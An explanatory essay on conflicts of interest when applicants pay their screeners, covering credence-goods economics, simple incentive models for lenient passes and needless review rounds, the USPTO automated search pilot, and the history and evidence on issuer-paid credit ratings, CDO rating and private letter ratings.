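# When applicants pay the AI that screens them: leniency, unneeded work and the comparison with paid AI safety evaluations

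## How payment can bend a screener's judgment

In applicant-pays screening, the party that needs an approval also pays the reviewer who grants or refuses it. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Car owners pay the garages that test their exhaust, builders may pay a private firm to check their plans against the building code, and some developers of advanced AI pay outside evaluators to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Software does a growing share of this reviewing, which changes what a review costs and therefore what a reviewer gains by doing too little or too much.

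Every such arrangement has three parties. The applicant needs approval. The screener, which may be a person, a firm or a program, decides whether the applicant passes. The relying party, such as an investor who buys a bond or a tenant who moves into a building, acts on the result without paying for it. Applicants mostly want to pass quickly and at low cost, while relying parties want a pass to mean that the applicant met the standard.

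A screener can fail in two ways. Lenient screening passes applicants who do not meet the stated standard, which harms the relying party, sometimes years later. Unneeded work consists of comments, corrections, repairs or repeat reviews that the standard does not require, and it burdens the applicant immediately. People who distrust rating agencies usually worry about leniency, while people who distrust car mechanics worry about unneeded repairs. In both trades the customer pays the person who makes the judgment, so payment alone does not determine which way the judgment is biased.

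### Four questions about a paid screener

Who chooses the screener, what the fee depends on, and who checks the screener's work matter at least as much as who pays, though arguments about conflicts of interest often consider only the last of these.

The answers can vary independently. A Florida building owner may hire a private provider, a licensed professional who reviews plans in place of the city. The owner also pays for a city review, but cannot choose a different city to do it. Screeners may charge a flat fee per application, a fee for each round of review, or a fee due only on a pass, and some earn most of their money on repairs that follow a failed test. The US patent office, for example, charges by the round. eCFR's *Patent application and reexamination processing fees*, the online text of the federal regulations, lists a large company's fee as $1,500 for its first request to continue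 an examination and $2,860 for every later request on the same application. Some screeners also face a back-check, an independent repeat of part of their work, while others learn of a mistake only when a bond defaults or a wall cracks.

A recent pilot at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which grants patents, shows that applicants can pay for screening by software without choosing the software. USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, allowed applicants from 20 October 2025 to file a paid petition for an automated search before a human examiner took up the application. The search looks for prior art, meaning earlier documents that may show the invention is not new. The regulations set the fee for this type of petition at $450, reduced to $180 for small entities and $90 for micro entities.

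USPTO ran its own AI system, and applicants had no say in it. The system compared an application's classification, description, claims and abstract with US and foreign patent documents, and returned up to ten documents in order of relevance. USPTO kept the names of applicants, inventors and owners out of the training data because they might bias the model. It also dismissed any second petition for the same application, so nobody could pay again in the hope of a better list.

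The list decided nothing by itself. According to USPTO's page for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program*, they did not have to respond to it. They could amend the application, ask for a delay, or abandon it. A human examiner then considered the listed documents in the same way as others in the office's files. The applicant paid for the search, but the office chose the screener and charged the same fee whatever the search found. Only refunds depended on the result, because the office had to return the search fee and any excess claims fees to an applicant who abandoned the application after seeing the list. This gave the office at most a weak reason to be lenient, and an abandoned application also saved an examiner's time.

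Applicants paid for only about five months. USPTO waived the fee for petitions filed on or after 23 March 2026, to remove "any financial barriers", and raised its target from 1,600 applications to 3,200. In April USPTO (2026) moved the deadline from 20 April to 1 June. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) describes the extension as a push for more participants. The programme has since closed. The office planned to study whether early search results help applicants and whether it could produce them at scale. It did not plan to study the fee, so the pilot is a useful example of this kind of payment arrangement but provides little evidence of how payment affects results.

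### Why an expert may sell too much or too little

Economists have studied paid judgment mostly through doctors and mechanics. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compares credence goods with three kinds of purchase that are easier to judge. Motorists know what petrol is before paying for it, shoppers have to inspect clothes first, and drinkers learn about a wine by drinking it. After a car repair, the owner knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

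Darby and Karni argued in 1973 that sellers in such a market, even a competitive one, will persistently prescribe services that are enough to solve the problem but are not necessary. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the argument and attributes the problem to two features of the market. First, only the seller knows what the customer needs. Second, it is cheaper for one firm to diagnose and treat than for two firms to split the work, because a mechanic who has already opened the engine may as well fix it, so the person who prescribes the remedy also sells it.

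*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a model that shows when this happens and when the opposite does. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one, and knows only that the major one has probability h. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes either. In the case of a car repair, if a customer with the major problem gets the cheap treatment, the car still doesn't start. This is undertreatment. If a customer with the minor problem gets the expensive treatment, the car starts, and the customer can't tell this overtreatment from proper service. Customers are therefore satisfied with every combination of need and treatment except undertreatment. The model also includes overcharging, in which the seller supplies the cheap treatment but bills for the expensive one. Customers can guard against overcharging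 by asking to see the replaced part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider customers who can verify which treatment they received but cannot hold the seller liable for choosing the wrong one. They prove that the seller's honesty then depends on each treatment's markup, which is its price less its cost. For example, a patch might cost a mechanic $100 and a new engine $1,000. If the mechanic charges $150 for a patch and $1,300 for an engine, the profit is $50 on a patch and $300 on an engine, so every customer gets an engine. If the engine's price drops to $1,020, the patch is more profitable and every customer gets a patch, even those who need a new engine. The mechanic loses nothing by telling the truth only when both jobs are equally profitable, as they are when the engine's price is $1,050.

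Let h be the share of customers with the major problem, v the value of a working car, and k₁ and k₂ the costs of the cheap and expensive treatments. Selling everybody the expensive treatment wastes (1 − h)(k₂ − k₁) per customer, and selling everybody the cheap one wastes h(v − k₂ + k₁). If one customer in five has the major problem, a working car is worth $3,000, and the expensive treatment costs $900 more than the cheap one, unneeded engines waste $720 per customer and useless patches waste $420.

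In the model, the market can remove fraud at no cost. Customers who see the prices can work out the seller's incentives and avoid sellers with unequal markups, so sellers end up posting equal ones. But this result depends on demanding assumptions. All customers must have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on a repair, they must accept treatment once diagnosed, and they must know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves describe as a very strong assumption. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, and gave the two competing garages queues of varying length. They found no equilibrium free of fraud. Much of the disagreement is about whether customers are alike and can infer a seller's incentives from the price list. An applicant would struggle to infer those incentives from the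 subscription price of a review program.

Field studies give the pessimists a good deal of support. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews many of them. In one experiment, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. In an Athens study, about 45 percent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent asked for more than the distance justified. The car-repair experiment matters most here because, as Chiu and Karni report, it also found mechanics who prescribed too little.

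An applicant who gets a careless pass has little reason to complain, unlike a motorist whose car still will not start after a repair. The applicant wanted a pass, and the harm falls on a relying party who never met the screener. Screening therefore lacks the natural check on undertreatment that the standard model assumes. Unneeded work is as hard to recognise in screening as in car repair. *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets* (Karni, 2022) studies the closely related case of preventive dental care and car servicing, where the customer cannot judge the need either before or after the service, and finds that fraud is a common outcome in equilibrium.

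The markup result also applies to fees. Under a flat fee, a glance and a full review bring in the same money, but the glance costs less to provide, so it has the larger markup. Under a fee per round, each added round brings its own markup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to two familiar arrangements that make sense as corrections for such incentives. The fixed part of a taxi fare rewards a driver for finding the next passenger rather than lengthening the current trip, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies stops doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe.

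### When a wrong pass pays

A rough calculation turns these ideas into something that evidence can test. Take a screener who has found that an applicant does not meet the standard. Failing the applicant may lose a client. Let s be the chance that a failed client leaves, and V the profit that the screener expects from that client's future business. An honest failure then costs s·V on average. Passing the applicant keeps the client but risks discovery. Let p be the chance that somebody catches the wrong pass, and D the resulting penalty, counting fines, a lost licence and the business of clients who need a screener with a good name. A wrong pass pays if

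s·V > p·D.

If V is $1,000, s is 0.3, p is 0.02 and D is $10,000, the wrong pass saves the screener $300 in expected business and risks $200 in expected penalties, for an expected gain of $100. If the chance of discovery doubles to 0.04, the expected penalty rises to $400 and the screener can expect to lose $100. The break-even chance of discovery is 0.03. Small changes in checking can outweigh a large commercial interest, provided that the penalty is real and the screener believes in it.

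The inequality depends on whether the party with an interest in the result can take its business elsewhere, not on who pays. If a regulator assigns the screener, s is zero even when the applicant pays the whole fee. If the applicant can try several screeners and keep the best result, s is high, and programs that return a verdict in minutes make it easy to try several. A fee due only on a pass adds to the temptation to be lenient. If that fee is F, the condition becomes F + s·V > p·D, which can hold even for a screener who will never see the applicant again.

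The calculation leaves out motives other than money. A reviewer may go easy on a client out of familiarity, or hold to the standard out of professional pride. The calculation also needs adjusting for software, because it is the vendor that has future business to protect. The vendor's interest affects the screening when staff set the threshold for a failure or tune the product on feedback from paying customers. A human inspector can bend one judgment for one valued client, whereas a vendor's setting applies to every applicant. However, an independent reviewer can run a stored application through a program again at little expense, so p may be cheaper to raise for software than for people.

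### When an extra round pays

Now suppose that the applicant already meets the standard, and the screener could ask for one more round anyway. Let r be the fee for a round and c the screener's cost of supplying it. The applicant may be annoyed enough to leave, with probability t. The extra round pays if

r − c > t·V.

If V is still $1,000, r is $150 and t is 0.1, the expected loss of business is $100. A human reviewer whose time costs $120 clears $30 on a needless round, which is less than that loss, so the round is unprofitable. A program that costs $2 to run clears $148 with the same applicant, standard and fee, so the round is profitable. If t stayed the same from round to round, a second and third needless round would be profitable too. In practice, t would rise as the applicant lost patience.

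The result depends on the fee r staying at the level charged when people did the work. With a cost c of $2, the extra round is no longer profitable once r falls below $102. Competition among vendors might push r well below that, in line with the prediction that equal markups win customers, but it might not if applicants cannot tell what a review costs or cannot leave partway through. Switching from per-round billing to a subscription sets r to zero and removes the motive for extra rounds, whatever the program costs to run.

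Sellers with more capacity than customers can be tempted to sell unneeded work, a problem that Darby and Karni examined, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer. A queue restrains a busy human reviewer, because inventing an extra round for one applicant delays a paying job for another. It hardly restrains an AI vendor, which can usually rent more computing power and so has spare capacity nearly all the time.

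The right-hand side also has no p·D term, because applicants seldom recognise needless work and regulators seldom look for it. A penalty that falls only on wrong passes may encourage such work. A screener who fears D can protect itself by raising every conceivable objection, and if it charges by the round, the applicant pays for that protection. A back-check therefore has to examine both whether a passed applicant should have failed and whether the comments on the others had any basis in the standard.

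Both inequalities can hold at the same time. A screener may ask for three rounds of trivial corrections, earn a fee for each, and then overlook the one serious defect because reporting it would lose the client. A long list of comments is therefore poor evidence that a screener is strict.

### What each arrangement predicts

An assigned screener on a flat fee faces neither temptation, because the applicant cannot leave, which makes s and t zero, and another round brings in no money. The screener may still be tempted to do very little. Suppose that a full review costs $120 in a reviewer's time, while a glance costs $10 and passes everybody. Skimping saves $110. If one applicant in five falls short of the standard, and the chance of discovery and the penalty are 2 percent and $10,000 as before, the expected penalty for skimping is 0.2 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $40. The reviewer gains by skimping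 until the chance of discovery reaches 5.5 percent. Software reduces this temptation, since cutting short a $2 review saves little, but a vendor can still save money on building and testing the program.

If applicants are assigned a screener but still pay a fee for each round, the problem is instead that the screener gains from adding any round whose fee exceeds its cost, since applicants can't switch to another screener. This applies only if the person or office that orders the round keeps the money. A salaried patent examiner does not keep the $1,500 fee for a continued examination, so patent fees are a weaker test of this incentive than the fee schedule suggests.

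Reforms often change several of these terms at once. A regulator that takes the choice of auditor away from the applicant may also change the fee and add back-checks in the same month. If wrong passes then fall, we can't tell which change caused it. The most informative comparisons vary the choice of screener while holding the standard and the fee fixed, or vary the fee while holding the choice fixed. The table assumes weak checking throughout, and its last two columns list the evidence that would support or undermine each prediction.

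| Who chooses | Fee | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Flat | Lenient screening, little unneeded work | Bond ratings rise when issuers can compare agencies, and bonds with the same rating then default more often | Ratings predict default equally well with and without a choice of agency |
| Applicant | Per round, or profit from repairs | Leniency where failed clients leave; unneeded work where an extra round is cheap to supply | Garages that depend on returning customers pass more dirty cars; code-review software billed by use makes more needless comments than software on subscription | Pass rates ignore repeat business, and needless comments are equally common under both kinds of billing |
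| A regulator or other third party | Flat | Little effort, with errors that favour no client | Assigned pollution auditors measure carelessly until somebody repeats their measurements | Assigned auditors are just as accurate when nobody checks |
| A regulator or other third party | Per round | Unneeded work, little reason for leniency | Plan reviewers who keep a fee for each resubmission ask for more rounds on similar plans than reviewers who charge once | The number of rounds is the same under both fees |

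## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use a scale from AAA down to D, for default, and bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade. A company that issues a bond wants a high rating because investors will then accept a lower interest rate. Regulators also require banks and insurers to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, and they bar some funds from buying them.

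Issuers pay for most ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes the usual charge as a large fee when the agency first rates a bond, followed by a smaller fixed fee each year. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond cost up to $212,500 to rate. The fee depended on the bond's size, not its grade. Corporate ratings therefore resemble the case in which an applicant pays a flat fee to a screener it chooses, and the screener is expected to be too lenient.

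### How issuers came to pay

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, a business that depended on stopping subscribers from passing the ratings on. Becker and Milbourn cite the economist White's observation that the change to issuer fees in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of the fee by using the gap between the dates when Moody's and S&P began charging issuers. It compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, then rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging them too. A change in the economy would have moved both agencies' grades, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up.

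In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the yield on a bond by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Grades rose only where S&P probably earned larger fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. S&P may have been correcting grades that were too strict while investors were paying, but it would then have had little reason to raise only those bonds' grades.

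Before 1974, an issuer that disliked its S&P grade had no business to withdraw. Once S&P charged issuers a fee, a disappointed issuer could stop being a client. S&P's expected loss from this is the s·V of the earlier calculation, where s is the chance that a disappointed client leaves and V is what that client is worth.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings. Its main evidence is that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked securities in the right order, but not that each rating implied the right level of risk, which capital rules depend on. If AAA securities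 default 1 percent of the time and BBB securities 5 percent, the ranking is correct, but an insurer that set its capital assuming a 0.1 percent default rate for AAA would hold far too little.

### What Fitch's growth did to its rivals

An American company cannot easily shop for a rating on an ordinary bond. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, so an issuer cannot suppress a rating by refusing to pay. Competition between agencies might still change how they behave, and many policymakers expected it to improve ratings.

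Becker and Milbourn tested that expectation using the rise of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch produced fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They looked at whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more in the industries where Fitch's share grew more.

The two incumbents gave more generous ratings as Fitch's share grew. When that share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), firms' ratings rose by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine and became less certain. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

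Ratings also became less informative. Bond yields followed them less closely, and they predicted default less well. In one estimate, firms below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These ratios are imprecise because defaults made up only about 1 percent of the observations, but they are consistent with the other results.

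Fitch's share was unrelated to growth in an industry's borrowing, and accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. This suggests that the pattern did not arise because Fitch entered industries that were booming or hard to judge. Shopping does not explain it either, because bonds that carried a Fitch rating had slightly lower grades from the other two agencies, the reverse of what happened across whole industries. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the incumbents' concern for their reputations. An agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and a strong new rival reduces those profits. An agency that is caught then has less to lose, which lowers the penalty D in the earlier inequality, s·V > p·D.

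Competition can also improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn mention a study which found that the quality of insurance companies' ratings improved when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency in that market. Adding a second agency may therefore help, even though adding a third that competes for the same customers may do harm.

Issuers did have one opportunity to shop for ratings. Until July 2005, a widely used Lehman bond index classed a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P grades. After that, it used the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch grades. A bond rated BB+ by Moody's or S&P and BBB− by the other had counted as junk, but under the new rule a BBB− from Fitch made it investment grade. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite later work that found some evidence of shopping near the boundary between junk and investment grade.

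### How a CDO was rated before 2008

Shopping for ratings was much easier for complex securities. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a company that buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities and pays for it by selling notes in layers called tranches. Losses in the pool fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top tranche last, so a pool of mediocre loans can support a large AAA tranche. A larger AAA tranche let the CDO borrow more cheaply.

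*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how CDOs were rated. The underwriter, an investment bank, designed the CDO and usually knew the likely result before it applied, because it had free access to the agencies' rating software. It then sent an outline to a business manager at one or more agencies, who passed it to an analyst. Often the CDO had not yet bought all of its assets, so the analyst worked from a description of what it planned to buy.

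The analyst made assumptions about how often the assets would default, how much investors would recover, and how far defaults would happen together. A simulation turned these into a range of possible losses. If the AAA standard allowed a default probability of q, the analyst looked for the loss level x for which

Pr(loss ≥ x) = q.

Roughly, the part of the pool above x could then be rated AAA. For example, if losses had only that small chance of reaching 30 percent, the top 70 percent of the deal qualified. The assumption about defaults happening together strongly affected the estimated chance of very large losses, but analysts had little history from which to estimate how often defaults would coincide.

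The bank and the agency then discussed the assumptions. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang add that the bank could tell one agency about another's preliminary result. If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract, keep the unfavourable result private, and use a different agency. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

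After agreement, the agency's committee released preliminary ratings and the bank sold the notes. The sale usually depended on the ratings, since the offering documents listed the minimum rating each tranche had to receive.

Agencies were more tempted to be lenient on these deals than on corporate bonds, for two reasons. First, the bank controlled the information, so other agencies could not publish ratings it had not asked for. Second, an agency that refused to give a rating the bank could use earned only the contract-breaking fee, so most of its payment depended on giving one. This is close to a fee due only on a pass, the F in the earlier condition F + s·V > p·D.

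### Adjustments above the model

Griffin and Tang obtained data from one large agency on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the share that could be rated AAA under the agency's own model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84 percent of the deals, and the difference averaged 12.1 percentage points.

The agency's upward adjustments were largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the agency allowed an average of 69.4 percent AAA, compared with 42.6 percent under the model. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, but those factors did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. If analysts had been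 adding sound information that the model lacked, those deals should have done at least as well as the others.

The agency also applied its default standard leniently. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA notes met only its published standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either form of leniency, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, which would have lowered their value by about 20 percent. These figures come from the 2009 draft, but the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), confirms the main pattern, including that deals with larger adjustments were downgraded more severely.

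A study of one agency cannot show why it made the adjustments. Its analysts could have been overconfident, or they could have been responding to what a competitor would offer.

### Honest agencies with selective clients, or agencies that give way

Economists offer two main accounts of how issuer-paid ratings become inflated. In the first, every agency is honest, but the issuer publishes only the best rating it receives. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this ratings shopping and showed that it gets worse as securities become more complex, because the agencies then disagree more.

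An issuer can gain by choosing among agencies even if no analyst does anything wrong. Suppose two agencies estimate the proper AAA share of a deal without bias, and their independent errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An issuer that always uses the higher estimate gains 0.6 points on average. If the deal is so complex that the standard deviation is 15 points, the average gain is 8.5 points with two agencies and 12.7 with three. Disclosing how many agencies the issuer approached would largely solve the problem, because investors could then allow for the bias.

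In the second account, agencies lower their standards to win business, a practice Griffin, Nickerson and Tang call catering. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled an agency that weighs the fee for an inflated grade against the damage to its reputation. The agency inflates grades more when many investors trust ratings without question, because an issuer can then sell the security at a high price and will pay for the grade. It also inflates them more in a boom, when there are more deals to win and few defaults to expose a bad rating. Disclosing which agencies an issuer approached does little to fix this, because the published grades are wrong.

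The two accounts make different predictions about deals with more than one rating. If agencies are honest, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should be safer than one rated AAA by only one of them, because it has passed two real tests. If agencies cater to issuers, the second AAA adds little evidence of safety. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang studied 2,790 CDOs and found that investors accepted lower yields on AAA tranches with both ratings, yet those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with one.

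Both agencies' assumptions were available for 716 of the deals. The agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by an average of 30.3 percent, and their assumptions about correlation by 57.2 percent. In a common model, these differences implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5 percent. But in the wider sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3 percent of the money was in tranches that both rated AAA.

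Each agency adjusted its results toward those of its more lenient competitor, although both claimed to work independently. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by about 7 percent. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted its result upward by 3.5 percent. Later, the agency that had originally judged a deal riskier tended to downgrade it more, as though its analysts had returned to their first opinion.

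Some evidence favours simple shopping over catering. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang point out that those data stop before many of the downgrades. Their own evidence seems stronger, because it covers more of the collapse and includes the agencies' assumptions as well as their grades. It does not prove motive, however, since S&P could have had other information that happened to agree with Moody's view. Catering also depends on shopping, because an agency gives in to a client only if the client could go elsewhere.

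### Whether reputation keeps an agency honest

The agencies' usual reply is that a bad rating would cost them more than any client is worth. Becker and Milbourn quote S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". They also cite a study by Covitz and Harrison of ratings from 1997 to 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. The study covers only the early part of Fitch's growth and none of the CDO boom.

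Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) worked out when concern for reputation should stop keeping a rating agency honest. An agency has reason to rate complex products honestly as long as most of its income comes from other ratings, which a scandal would put at risk. Once complex products provide much of its income, it can profit by building a good reputation and then exploiting it. For example, if a scandal would cost an agency $100 million of ordinary business, and an undeserved AAA has a 2 percent chance of causing one, the expected loss is $2 million. Giving the undeserved AAA is then profitable if it brings in $3 million, but not if it brings in $1 million.

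The years before 2008 fit these conditions well. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn report that the industry's growth was concentrated in structured products. He, Qian and Strahan, as summarised by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that larger issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields from those issuers, so they were at least partly aware of the risk.

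Reputation is also a slow check, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before repayment is due, and an analyst may have left long before anybody can judge the rating. In 2008 staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, examined how they had rated mortgage securities and CDOs. The SEC reported that some agencies had struggled with the volume of deals and had not always disclosed significant parts of the rating process. S&P's president told Congress that the examination had found no evidence that his firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. His statement seems accurate about the emails and files the staff read, but researchers found the pattern of adjustments only by comparing hundreds of deals.

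### Whether investors would be better clients

If issuer fees cause leniency, going back to charging investors might fix it. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang cite two studies that found investor-paid ratings more accurate or otherwise better than issuer-paid ones. They also cite an early version of Xia (2014), which studied how S&P responded to competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay. S&P's corporate ratings improved, especially for companies that outsiders find hard to assess.

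Fitch's growth appears to have lowered the quality of S&P's ratings, while Egan-Jones appears to have raised it. This difference is plausible because Fitch competed with S&P for the same fees, whereas Egan-Jones did not depend on issuers for its income. Its grades also gave investors something to compare with S&P's, which made it more likely that somebody would notice an inflated grade. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those whose ratings were about to attract attention anyway.

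Investors can also have reasons to want inflated ratings. An insurer that must hold much more capital against a BB bond than a BBB bond would like a generous rating on a bond with a high yield. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits such investors. An investor who already holds a bond also has reason to dislike a downgrade. Charging investors removes the issuer's influence, but it produces honest ratings only if those investors want accuracy more than permission to take risks.

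### The plan to assign agencies by lottery

In May 2010 the US Senate passed a different reform, proposed by Senator Al Franken, as part of the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. Issuers of structured products would still have paid for ratings but would no longer have chosen who supplied the first one. The proposal's text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

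An issuer would have sent its request for a rating to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, made up mostly of investor representatives. The board would then have picked a qualified agency by a method like a lottery or rotation, and it could not ask which agency the issuer preferred. It would have evaluated the agencies every year, partly on how the securities they rated had performed, and could have given more work to the accurate ones. An agency could refuse a job if it explained why in writing.

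The plan would have reduced s, the chance of losing a disappointed client, to almost zero for the first rating. It would also have tied future income to accuracy. Like many reforms, it would have changed both how screeners were chosen and how good work was rewarded. A randomized trial of pollution auditors similarly combined random assignment with changes to pay and checking.

Congress did not enact the plan. The final act, signed in July 2010, required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC had to adopt the Senate's version unless it found a better one, but the quoted wording also allowed it to decide against setting up any system.

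The SEC sent its report to Congress in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the report discussed an assignment system, changes to an existing disclosure rule, and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable as the next step. The main objection to an assignment system was that issuers could still shop for favorable ratings. The Senate text allowed them to buy further ratings after the assigned one, and investors might have given more weight to those. Some agencies might also have declined to take part.

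The first objection seems weaker than it sounds, because under the Senate text an issuer could get extra ratings only if it also had an assigned one, and it had to tell the public which was which. Investors could have seen if the assigned agency had given a lower rating. A harder problem was the small number of experienced agencies. In 2011 eight agencies were registered to rate such securities, but the three largest accounted for about 94 percent of outstanding ratings. A lottery would either have kept choosing among those three or have sent complex deals to firms with little experience.

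The SEC did not adopt an assignment rule. It relied instead on Rule 17g-5, which is meant to reduce the same conflict of interest, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* explains. The rule requires those who arrange a structured product to let other agencies see the data they give to the agency they hire, so that a rival can publish its own rating. However, nobody pays the rival for this work, which weakens the rule. In 2014 the SEC adopted further rules, many of which took effect in June 2015. Among other things, they keep sales staff out of rating decisions. These measures make leniency easier to detect and the commercial pressure less direct, but the issuer still chooses which agency to hire.

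### Private ratings and American life insurers

The newest dispute concerns private letter ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that US insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they must hold. Contracts restrict wider disclosure of the ratings, which suits private credit (loans made outside banks and public bond markets).

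Insurers held $46 billion of privately rated assets in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, a rise from 1.5 to 12.2 percent of their bond portfolios, according to research at Columbia Business School reported by Private Equity Wire. Smaller agencies do much of this rating. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned that commercial pressure on these agencies could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness", according to the news report *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025).

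Private ratings combine several conditions that encourage leniency. The issuer wants a high grade, and the insurer that buys the debt may want one too, because a higher grade lets it hold less capital. Policyholders, who will depend on the insurer for decades, most need an accurate rating but never see it. Other investors and rival agencies cannot check it either, so p, the chance of discovery, is low.

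The best-known evidence of inflation comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Its Securities Valuation Office independently assesses some of the same securities, which provides a full back-check. Fi-Desk's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle* reports on the NAIC's study of 109 securities that moved to private ratings in 2023. Nearly all received higher grades than the office had given them, by an average of 2.74 notches. The gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. A three-notch increase moves a security from BB+, which is junk, to BBB+, which is comfortably investment grade.

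The 109 securities were probably not typical, because an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when the regulator's grade is low. The average gap therefore probably overstates inflation among private ratings in general, though shopping for ratings would produce just such a gap.

In December 2024, Fitch used the study's data to argue that smaller agencies inflate their grades. KBRA, one of the largest of the smaller agencies, replied that the NAIC had retracted the study months earlier and that Fitch wanted to win business in private credit. Fitch answered that earlier NAIC work supported similar conclusions. Both agencies earn fees from issuers, so neither is neutral in this dispute.

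The Columbia research judged ratings by credit losses instead of a second opinion, so its result does not depend on whether the regulator's office is too strict. The Royal Gazette reported in June 2026 that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade. KBRA disputed the broader conclusions and accepted only that there were "pockets of regulatory sensitivity". This kind of comparison can mislead if private loans differ from public bonds in ways the grade was never meant to capture, but a grade that insurers use to set capital should mean the same thing in both markets.

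Regulators have chosen to check the ratings rather than change how agencies are chosen. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its valuation office the power to review ratings and challenge any that do not reasonably reflect the risk. This power was due to take effect in January 2026. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* describes it as having begun then, but KBRA (2026) reported on 8 June that the NAIC had delayed it. Agencies have little reason to fear the reviews until they begin.

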